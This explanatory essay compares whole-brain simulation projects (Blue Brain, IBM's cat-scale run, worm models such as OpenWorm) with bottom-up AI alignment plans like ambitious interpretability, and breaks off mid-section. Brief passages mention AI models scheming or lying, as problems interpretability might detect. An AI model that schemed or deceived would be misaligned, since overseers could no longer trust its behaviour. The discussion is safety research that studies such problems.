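# What failed whole-brain simulation projects teach about bottom-up AI alignment research

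## What bottom-up understanding means, for brains and for AI models

Whole-brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce a brain's activity in a computer by modelling its cells and the connections between them. From 2005 onwards, several large programmes pursued all or part of this aim, including the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland and the European Union's Human Brain Project. Their leaders expected to understand the whole brain by modelling its parts in enough detail. The programmes failed only in the sense that they missed their announced goals. They also produced data, software and models that other scientists use.

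Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have similar plans. One group hopes to take AI models apart completely enough to judge whether they are safe. Another hopes to reach safe AI by copying human brains. How much the history of brain simulation counts against either plan depends on what it means to understand a system from its parts, and people have meant several things by that.

### Brains and artificial networks

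A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel along the cell's output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where an arriving spike makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, down to single synapses. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image every slice with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with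 about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The microscope images also show little about the molecules that set a synapse's strength, so a connectome shows that two neurons connect but not what effect the connection has.

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on this design. Its units hold numbers instead of producing spikes. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good, and after that the weights usually stay fixed. The numbers in the units, called activations, change with each input. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights, and anyone with full access to the model can read every weight and activation exactly. Neuroscientists don't have comparable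 access to brains. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once, cell by cell.

### Starting from the parts or from the task

Bottom-up research studies a system's smallest parts first and builds up to an account of what the whole does. Top-down research starts from a defined behaviour or function and looks for the parts that carry it out. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply ideas from neuroscience to AI, class mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up and representation engineering as top-down. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, often using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Representation engineering begins with a concept and searches the model's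 activity for the pattern that corresponds to it.

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the classic case for starting at the top. Marr (1982) held that understanding an information-processing machine requires answering questions at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. These rules define addition, so a person who knows what the register is for can work out what it must compute without opening it. The middle level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure,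 it applies to them. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry whenever a sum exceeds nine, but binary digits would work as well. The bottom level concerns what physically carries out the algorithm, such as gears, transistors, or a child with a pencil. The child and the transistors may be following the same algorithm.

Because each level leaves so much choice at the others, Marr thought that facts about the material would never be enough. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, was "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". The structure of feathers makes sense only after we understand aerodynamics. An earlier working paper, Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, makes the same point with physics. Physicists describe heat at its own level, rather than writing a wave equation for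 every particle, and then show that this description agrees with the one at the particle level.

The cash register example makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because everyone knows what a cash register is for. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for a patch of cortex or a large language model, which is a fair reason to begin with the parts. Knowing the hardware also helps, as He and colleagues point out, because the hardware limits which algorithms the system could be running.

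Marr's levels are easy to confuse with levels of size. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) warn that Marr did not mean levels in the ordinary sense, in which a whole stands at a higher level than its parts. A single gear and the complete set of gears both belong to the register's material. A scientist can therefore work upwards from one synapse to an entire brain and still have described only the bottom of Marr's three levels.

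The same can happen with AI. Suppose that a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. One kind of claim is that the model can do this. A second is that it first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, then picks the verb. A third is that certain units encode the subject's number. He and colleagues found that interpretability research had mostly produced claims of the third kind. They judged that the top-level questions about deception, which matters for safety, were relatively underexplored, including what would count as lying in an AI system.

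### Simulation and emulation

Neuroscientists often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably for any running model of neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the terms more strictly. It defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outward results, and an emulation as one that does so by reproducing the system's internal causal workings.

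They also give a mathematical version. Let the original system have a state *x*, which changes step by step according to a rule *f* and the inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once each state of one system is paired with exactly one state of the other. Taken literally, the definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow without limit, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

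Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so a model can fit the text very well and still work differently inside. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a current plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. By the strict definition, a model that learns to reproduce such recordings is a simulation unless its inner dynamics also match the brain's.

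An emulation does not have to copy everything. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and memory but ignores the electronics, because the computer's logic does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. Physicists use the term scale separation for cases like this, where the larger scale can be modelled without the smaller one. Turbulent fluids lack it. Whether brains have it, and at what scale, is an open empirical question, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Most participants at their 2007 workshop guessed that a model would need to include at least the spiking of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them.

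### Two bottom-up plans for safe AI

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. For example, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's team aims for models that "remain helpful, honest, and harmless".

Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer an AI model fully enough to support strong claims about its safety. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Leo Gao, in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, argues that such knowledge could settle questions that a model's behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming, and that it is more likely to carry over to future models than a fix that works for unknown reasons. Two prominent teams have nevertheless turned to nearer goals. *Interpretability team priorities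 update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the change at Anthropic, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains the one at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing and judging work on a model's internals by measurable progress on specific safety problems.

Whole-brain emulation would scan a brain in detail and build a software model that reproduces its internal workings. In the strongest version, the model would be of one particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some supporters hope AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. The plan does not depend on a theory of how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that the builders need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules for how its parts change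 from moment to moment, plus enough understanding of function to know which data matter and how to test the result.

### Four things a project can achieve

A project that models a brain or an AI system can build a large model, reproduce the system's behaviour, correctly predict how the system responds when perturbed, or explain the system in a way that people can use. Each of these can occur without the next, though announcements often conflate them.

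Size is the number of parts in the model. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations on large clusters of graphics processors that used simplified neurons and synapses and approached the scale of the human brain. These feasibility tests showed that the hardware could store and update that many parts at once. Nobody has the wiring diagram of a human brain to put into the model, so the tests could not show that the resulting activity matched a human brain's.

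A model can match the original's outputs and still be wrong about how the original works internally. A perturbation, a deliberate change to one part of a system, will expose the error. For example, a cash register that adds in decimal and one that adds in binary both show 42 for 27 + 15. If the carrying step is disabled in each, the decimal register drops the ten from 7 + 5 and shows 32, while the binary one shows 20. A decimal model of the binary register would therefore match its output on every sale but wrongly predict the effect of this fault. Marr had encountered this problem with an algorithm that he and Tomaso Poggio devised for seeing depth with two eyes. It could solve test pictures made of random dots, but evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it.

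Brain modellers call this difficulty underdetermination, meaning that many different sets of parameters fit the same measurements equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often cannot single out one set. They call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and record what follows.

Correct prediction under perturbation is a much harder test, but a model can pass it without explaining anything. For example, a researcher can delete any unit from an exact copy of an artificial network, run the copy, and learn precisely what the same deletion would do to the original. Yet Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli observed that most machine-learning researchers would readily admit that they do not understand these networks, although they can simulate them completely. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover,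 2021) takes up this argument. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise allow that science might learn every component and interaction in the brain without gaining any insight into how they produce intelligence.

Stating exactly what an explanation must add is harder. Under Gurushankar and Grover's demanding definition, people who claim to have reverse-engineered a circuit must supply a short procedure that takes a desired behaviour and returns a minimal set of changes to the circuit that would produce that behaviour. The procedure must be short so that it can't store a full simulation and try every change in turn. Gurushankar and Grover prove, under certain assumptions, that no single procedure can meet this standard for every possible system. They also work through small systems that do meet it, so the proof leaves open whether people could explain a particular brain circuit or AI model this way.

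Leo Gao proposes measuring progress toward understanding AI models instead of defining the end point. One test replaces a model's real activations with the values that an explanation predicts and checks whether the model still performs as well. A commenter on Gao's post objected that no human can fully understand an AI model, because models take in more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one narrow question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. This objection is much weaker against an explanation that lets an engineer find and repair a particular fault than against an explanation of everything.

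The two plans for safe AI need different items from this list. An emulation could serve its purpose without an explanation if it responded as the original brain would to situations nobody had recorded. Ambitious interpretability starts with a system that researchers can already copy and perturb at will, so the only task left is to explain it.

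## The Blue Brain Project: simulating cortex cell by cell, 2005–2024

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL (École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne), founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 and directed it until it closed at the end of 2024. He was known for experiments on synapses, especially on how the timing of two neurons' spikes alters the connection between them. He planned to work from the bottom up by modeling the cells of the cortex (the outer layer of the brain), connecting them, and running the result on a supercomputer. The Swiss government funded the project. IBM joined as a partner to show what its Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, could do.

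### Simulation before theory

Modellers often start with an idea of what a circuit does and build a small model to test it, but Markram wanted to build first. According to Yves Frégnac's *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), Markram reasoned that scientists did not yet understand the brain, but animal experiments had taught them enough to start building a digital one, and simulations would then add to knowledge much as real experiments do. Frégnac, a neuroscientist and critic of the project, calls this an act of faith.

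The argument for this approach started from the fact that laboratories cannot measure everything. In a piece of rat cortex smaller than a third of a cubic millimetre, Markram's team later counted 27,625 kinds of connection between types of neuron, far too many to test one by one. But biological measurements constrain each other. The number of synapses in a block of tissue, for example, depends on how many cells it holds and how long their branches are, so a model that has to fit all the known facts at once may be able to fill in some of the unknown ones. *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) adds that scientists need models with explicit neurons and connections to understand how a network produces a response, because describing which stimuli a neuron responds to gives little insight into this.

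The team could not determine from data alone which parts to put in the model. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), pointed out that Markram had chosen the neuron as the basic unit, when the crucial unit might be smaller, such as the ion channels in a neuron's membrane. Olds thought neuroscience lacked the theory needed to settle this.

Markram expressed no such doubt in his early public statements. By 2008 his team had a running model of a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex that he regarded as a building block of the whole. "Now we just have to scale it up," he told the journalist Jonah Lehrer (*Out of the Blue*, 2008). In his 2009 TED talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, he described the mission as "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He also said that year that "we can do it in 10 years" (quoted in Scientific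 American), which set a deadline of 2019 for a working model of a human brain.

### Building a piece of rat cortex

Six years after the talk, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented the project's central result, a model of a small volume of a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

The team began by recording from and staining more than 14,000 neurons in living slices of tissue, of which 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify by shape. The team traced 1,009 of these into the computer in three dimensions. With help from published descriptions, they identified 55 types of shape. Slicing had cut off many branches, so they used an algorithm to regrow the missing ends. They then made copies of each cell, varying the branch angles and lengths slightly so that no two would be identical.

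Next came electrical behaviour. The team applied a standard set of current pulses to more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 types, including cells that fire steadily and cells that stutter. Combining shape with electrical behaviour gave 207 types of neuron. To model them, the team used a method that goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 account of the spike in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The modeller divides a neuron into short segments called compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage, and adds up the currents flowing in and out. In its standard form, the equation for compartment *i* is:

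Cᵢ dVᵢ/dt = Σₖ gₖ(Eₖ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Σₛ gₛ(Eₛ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Vᵢ is the voltage across the compartment's membrane, and dVᵢ/dt is its rate of change. Cᵢ is the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge needed to shift the voltage by one unit. The first sum is the current through ion channels, which are proteins that let charged atoms cross the membrane. For each class of channel *k*, gₖ is the conductance, or how easily current passes, and Eₖ is the voltage at which the current through that class stops. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments *j*, where Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the path between the two compartments. The third sum is the current through the compartment's synapses *s*, whose conductance gₛ rises briefly after a spike arrives. Iᵢ is any current an experimenter injects.

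Spikes arise because many channels open and close with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the conductance of such a channel class as:

gₖ = ḡₖ mᵃ hᵇ

Here ḡₖ is the conductance with every channel open, *m* and *h* are numbers between 0 and 1 that follow the voltage with a delay, and the exponents *a* and *b* depend on the class. When the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further. A moment later the sodium channels close, potassium channels open, and the voltage falls.

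Markram and colleagues used 13 classes of channel. They did not know how densely each class covered each part of a cell, so they used an algorithm to find the values of ḡₖ that best reproduced features such as the height, width and frequency of spikes. They then copied these values into other cells of the same type, tested the copies on stimuli not used for fitting, and kept the roughly 40% that behaved within the natural range. This left 121,231 distinct model neurons. The team still simplified each axon (the output fibre), simulating only its first stretch and replacing the rest with a time delay.

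To place the cells, the team needed to know how densely neurons fill the cortex. Published counts ran from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team's own count was about 108,700. They chose a six-sided column of 0.29 cubic millimetres, about two millimetres tall, and filled it with some 31,000 neurons in the measured proportions. They built 42 versions, using measurements from five individual animals and their average, to see how far the results depended on chance.

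The wiring was the most speculative step, because nobody had a connectome of this tissue. The team inferred one from geometry. An algorithm found every place where an axon of one model cell came close enough to touch a dendrite (an input branch) of another, about 638 million places. Real neurons form synapses at only a small fraction of such contacts, so the algorithm deleted some at random. It then removed all contacts between pairs of cells that touched at too few points, and disconnected more pairs until the spacing of synapses along axons matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained, forming some 8 million connections between neurons.

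Nobody had measured the strength of most kinds of connection either. Where measurements existed, the model's synapses produced weaker responses than real ones. The team concluded that the published conductances were too low and raised them until the responses matched. The increase was about threefold for excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to spike, and about twofold for inhibitory synapses, which make it less likely to. The team then used averages of the corrected values for all the unmeasured connections.

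### How the model compared with living tissue

Markram and colleagues write that their simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". This is true in the sense that they did not change the parameters when they tested the whole network, but they had already fitted the channel densities and adjusted the synaptic strengths using data from single cells and pairs of cells.

Some of the tests concerned structure. The model had 184 million synapses, close to the 182 million estimated from electron microscopy. However, 147 million of these came from neurons outside the column, and the team calculated that number by filling the leftover space on the dendrites at a published density. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about which neurons connect to which. A separate electron-microscope study of mouse cortex provided a better test of the wiring rules. It had found that connected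 neurons often share more synapses than chance contact would produce, and the same analysis gave comparable results on the model. The model predicted synaptic strengths moderately well, with predicted and measured responses correlating at 0.6 on ten kinds of connection not used in the adjustment.

The most impressive test of the model was a change in calcium level. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release their chemical signal, and experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much of it as in a living brain. At the higher level, neurons in the simulated tissue fired together in slow bursts, about one per second. When the team lowered the calcium in the model, the bursts gave way to irregular firing. They then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. The model had correctly predicted how the network would respond to the intervention, although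 the team had built in calcium's effect on individual synapses from earlier experiments.

They then compared the model with four findings from living animals. A simulated whisker flick produced a mix of responses reasonably similar to that recorded in adult rats, except that too few neurons reduced their firing. Excitation and inhibition rose and fell together and largely cancelled out, as some theorists had proposed. Groups of three neurons fired in precise repeating sequences. Some neurons fired more when the surrounding population did and others fired independently of it, although the model had somewhat too many of the first kind.

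All four comparisons used a calcium level close to the boundary between bursting and irregular firing, and the team reports that these effects appeared only there. Calcium could therefore be set to a value that made the network behave realistically, even with every other parameter fixed. Frégnac, drawing on a 2015 commentary by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice, makes the related criticism that the model's elaborate detail may have contributed little to the result, because some of the quantities that controlled the network's excitability came from simple formulas for synaptic release.

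The model also had clear limits, most of which its makers listed. It left out the brain's supporting cells, its blood vessels, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once, and plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. It did not reproduce the slow alternation between active and silent periods that researchers see in living cortex. Four-fifths of the synapses on its neurons should have carried signals from elsewhere in the brain, but the simulations replaced those signals with injected current or a rough imitation of input from the thalamus, the brain's main sensory relay.

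### How would anyone know it was right?

Koch and Buice proposed judging such a model by a biological imitation game, after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. The biologist Deric Bownds quotes their commentary at length in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (2015). In the game, a trained observer receives the responses of living tissue and of the simulation to the same input and has to say which is which. The game also gives modellers a rule for choosing the level of detail, which is to add a mechanism only if the observer can detect its effect on a chosen set of measurements.

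Koch and Buice praised the model as an impressive scaffold but found no rigorous argument for its level of detail. The team had not shown, for example, that the electrically active dendrites of the large cells in layer 5 made any difference, or that the channel equations needed exactly as much detail as they had. The team did run "knockout" simulations, silencing particular layers and cell types to see what each contributed, but these did not test whether simpler neurons would have done just as well.

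Koch and Buice compared brain simulation with weather forecasting, which has improved greatly since the first computer forecasts in 1950. Forecasters also have to choose which physical processes to model and at what scale, but they have an advantage Blue Brain lacked, which is a definite question to answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

Frégnac points out that the imitation game has its own weakness. Different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce identical spikes, so a model might match the recorded spikes while getting the currents behind them wrong. An observer who also saw the currents could catch the error, so the test's strictness depends on which measurements it includes.

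Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies connectomes, had raised a more basic objection some years before the 2015 paper. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, he credited Markram with realistic model neurons but argued that nobody knew how to connect them. The project relied on Peters' rule, which says that synapses form by chance wherever axons and dendrites meet. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected many more. Incorrect wiring would make the simulation wrong, though he acknowledged that Markram could add real wiring data later.

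The pruning steps in the 2015 model partly met this objection by making the wiring less random than Peters' rule would. But statistical rules can give the right average number of connections between two types of cell and still get the individual connections wrong. If an animal's memories and skills depend on which particular neurons connect, a model wired by averages will not contain them. Researchers can now check such rules against measured wiring from the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described in the previous section. Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* reports that the mapping revealed unexpected behaviour among inhibitory cells.

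Seung also complained that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success. Noah Hutton, who saw the TED talk at 22 and spent ten years documenting the project for his film *In Silico*, describes a conversation with Seung about this in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*. The project had shown Hutton striking animations of simulated activity, and Seung asked how he would know whether the activity was right or wrong if it had looked different. Hutton could not answer. When Hutton asked a junior Blue Brain scientist how the project would find the right amount of variability for its model, she replied that "we can never know". Her answer is stronger than the evidence requires, since the 2015 paper compared the model's variability with that of real neurons on several measures. It is more persuasive for a whole human brain, for which no comparable recordings exist.

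Markram replied that critics had mistaken the project's purpose. "We're building a facility to build brain models," he said in a 2011 interview that Frégnac quotes. He compared the end product to a large telescope or a hospital scanner, on which scientists would book half a day to test a hypothesis. The 2015 work offers some support for this view. By combining scattered measurements in one model, the team discovered that the accepted cell counts were too low and found signs that published synaptic strengths were also too low. Sean Hill, one of the project's senior scientists, said in Vice's *Behold a Virtual Slice of Rat Brain* that nobody had tried to integrate all the facts about one circuit before.

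However, the reply fails as a defence of the 2009 promise. Creating a facility for building models is a different goal from completing a simulation of a human brain, and much easier to achieve. Markram later said that if a simulation did not work, scientists could at least conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough". That conclusion would be useful if it identified what was missing, but the model contains thousands of fitted or inferred values, so a mismatch could have many causes.

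### The cat-scale simulation

Markram himself had attacked a rival, IBM's Dharmendra Modha, for overstating the importance of a large simulation. In November 2009, Modha announced at a supercomputing conference that his team had simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex. The simulation ran on 147,456 processors, at best 83 times slower than real time, and each neuron was a single compartment that followed a simple formula for spiking (Modha 2009, *Archives for 2009*). The table compares it with the Blue Brain model of 2015.

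| | IBM, 2009 | Blue Brain, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.62 billion | about 31,000 |
| Synapses | 8.61 trillion | about 37 million |
| Model of a neuron | one compartment, simple spiking formula | many compartments, up to 13 classes of ion channel |
| Source of wiring | mainly statistics from cat cortex | cell shapes and measured densities |
| Learning at synapses | included | left out |

The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. According to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he also called the announcement a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". He objected that IBM modeled neurons as points, without branches or detailed ion channels.

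Markram was right that the network was nothing like a cat's brain, but Modha had not said that it was. IEEE Spectrum reports that Modha kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". Modha said in his announcement that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that the model was not learning the image his team showed it. The prize judges were rewarding a feat of computing, and the simulation deserved its award on that basis. But naming a network after an animal with a similar number of neurons encourages people to treat the neuron count as a measure of how much of the animal the model reproduces. IBM's announcements went from 40% of a mouse in 2006 to a rat in 2007 and a cat in 2009, with a human-scale simulation forecast for 2019. Each step required a bigger computer but no new knowledge of how a cat or a rat thinks.

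Seung saw that Markram's criticism could also apply to Blue Brain. Anyone can run a huge number of equations and say that they resemble a brain, he wrote, so how could people tell that Markram's model was better? The number of ion channels per neuron also measures what goes into a model, so the evidence had to come from the model's behavior. The rival models behaved more similarly than the table makes them appear. Modha's team also reported waves of activity that spread much as they do in real cortex, and swings between active and quiet periods. Frégnac notes that large models produce such patterns at many different levels of biological detail. These general similarities to real cortex could not show that Blue Brain's extra detail was necessary. A specific prediction like the calcium result is better evidence, although a simpler model might have made it too.

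### From a human brain to a mouse brain

About three years into filming, Hutton noticed that Blue Brain had produced beautiful images of simulated rat cortex but made little progress towards a human brain. Its leaders had begun to talk of a larger venture, which became the European Union's Human Brain Project. *In Silico* came out in 2020, a year after the promised date. By the end of the film, Blue Brain's heads of brain simulation and of neurorobotics are leaving. Frégnac shares many of Hutton's doubts but finds the film one-sided, because it concentrates on Markram and covers little of the project's scientific and technical work. He also reports that by 2021 Blue Brain had moved its official end point to 2050.

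The project ended much sooner. In October 2024, EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) announced that the project would close at the end of that year. Its scientists had continued to build larger models. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes one that covers most of the young rat's somatosensory cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, including connections between neighbouring regions that the 2015 model had lacked. Its makers also studied how far the shapes and positions of neurons can determine their wiring and found limits, which supports part of Seung's objection. A companion effort produced a detailed model of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The project released both models publicly, with the tools for using them.

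The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* measures the project against a different goal from the one in the TED talk. It uses "mission accomplished" to mean having overcome most of the obstacles to semi-automatically building models of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. The mouse model is detailed for most regions and simplified for the less studied ones. It represents an average mouse rather than emulating an individual animal's brain, and the project does not claim otherwise.

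According to the Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*, the project modelled 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses in total. The TED talk was about a brain with 100 trillion synapses, more than a thousand times as many.

The project still left behind a substantial body of work, including some 300 papers and more than 18 million lines of code. Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists a public collection of over 260 software repositories, more than 5,000 digitally traced neurons and over 100,000 electrical recordings. The team also shared more than a million recordings of potassium channels and a three-dimensional atlas of the cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. These data remain useful even to scientists who reject whole-brain simulation, because smaller models of cortex also require cell shapes and recordings.

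The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, has carried on the work since 2025. It runs virtual laboratories where scientists can explore the data, change a model to include their own measurements or hypotheses, and run experiments on it. This is close to the facility Markram described in 2011.

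## Simulating a worm with 302 neurons, 1986–2025

The Blue Brain team had to infer the wiring of rat cortex from the shapes of its cells, because nobody had a connectome for it. Scientists have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. The worm's nervous system varies so little between individuals that biologists have named each of the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons, and ordinary computers have been able to handle a network of that size for decades. Yet by 2025 no team had produced an emulation of the worm that other scientists accepted, which suggests that brain simulation lacked more than wiring data and computing power.

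John White's group at the MRC Laboratory in Cambridge made the map. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the group's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the job, so White's group traced neurons through printed micrographs by hand with coloured pens. After more than a decade they had charted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (channels that pass current directly between cells) and 2,000 junctions with muscles. They combined sections from five animals, including a larva and a male. The map still had a major gap in the ventral cord, a nerve bundle along the worm's underside. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney et al., 2009) updated the map with new microscopy. Other teams have since mapped about ten more worms and found that two worms of the same age can differ in up to 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, although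 mostly the same neurons touch each other.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, explains the problem with a very simple model, in which neuron *i* becomes active when:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ > θᵢ

Here xⱼ is the activity of neuron *j*, and θᵢ is the threshold neuron *i* has to reach. The weight wᵢⱼ is the effect of *j* on *i*, positive if *j* excites it and negative if *j* inhibits it. A connectome shows which weights can differ from zero, but it gives only hints about their values and does not give the thresholds. Modellers often estimate a weight's strength from the number of synapses between the two cells, and guess its sign from the genes each cell uses. The guessed sign can be wrong. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but excites it by releasing another.

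Real worm neurons are more complicated than this model. In most of them, voltage probably rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking. How it changes depends on each cell's ion channels, which scientists have measured in only a few cells. Neurons also communicate outside synapses, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can work this way, and none appear in a wiring diagram.

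Finally, the weights of a worm's neural connections change. A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food without growing new neurons, presumably by strengthening or weakening existing connections. Kaufman proposed a test that a model of an average worm with fixed weights would fail. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan both groups, and check whether the simulated worms responded as their originals had.

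### The first attempts

Kaufman (2011) found in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* that three groups had set out to simulate the whole animal before 2010. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, planned to include the body, every neuron and all the senses, but published papers only on parts of the model. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Japan released an initial report in 1998 and apparently nothing more.

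Hiroshima University's Virtual C. elegans project got further, and around 2004 it had a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. The team did not know the connection weights, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to search for values that produced the right reaction. Kaufman called this "kind of cheating". The search could show that the wiring was capable of producing the behaviour, but other weights could have produced it too, and nothing tied the chosen set to a real worm. With enough training, a model containing the worm's wiring can even walk in the body of a simulated fly, a case covered later with the fruit fly models.

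### OpenWorm

OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution that the software engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. In early 2011, Idili, Stephen Larson and a few others started the project with volunteers. They were soon joined by two Russian researchers who had already built a mechanical worm. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The volunteers combined a model of the neurons with a simulated soft body in fluid, and released all of it openly.

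Scientists disagreed at the start about whether simulating the worm was worthwhile. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman what David Hall, who had spent years collecting anatomical data on the worm, had advised. Hall suggested that nobody spend time simulating it from existing data, because so little was known about how its neurons and synapses function. Larson replied that a simulation could use provisional values for the missing quantities and would show experimenters which ones to measure first.

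The gaps mostly remained. OpenWorm relied largely on data from dead worms. Recordings existed for only a small share of the ion channels, so the team borrowed values from other species. In 2015 Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal. An OpenWorm roadmap lists what works today, including 95 muscles, a body in simulated fluid, and 302 identical neurons. *DD002* (2026), an OpenWorm design document, defines success as movement within 15% of measurements from real worms, which is a clear criterion but covers only the worm's output.

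In 2014, news stories reported that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind into a robot, but Kaufman found that Timothy Busbice, an OpenWorm co-founder, had apparently set every connection to either +1 or −1.

### Nemaload and the forecast for 2020

David Dalrymple, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought a connectome was the wrong place to start. In a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he compared it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed, leaving only the wires. His project, Nemaload, would gather the missing information from living worms using optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light by adding a gene for a light-sensitive protein. An automated system would stimulate individual neurons thousands of times, using a statistical model to choose the next one. The neurons would also glow when active, so the system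 could record the effects on the rest of the network.

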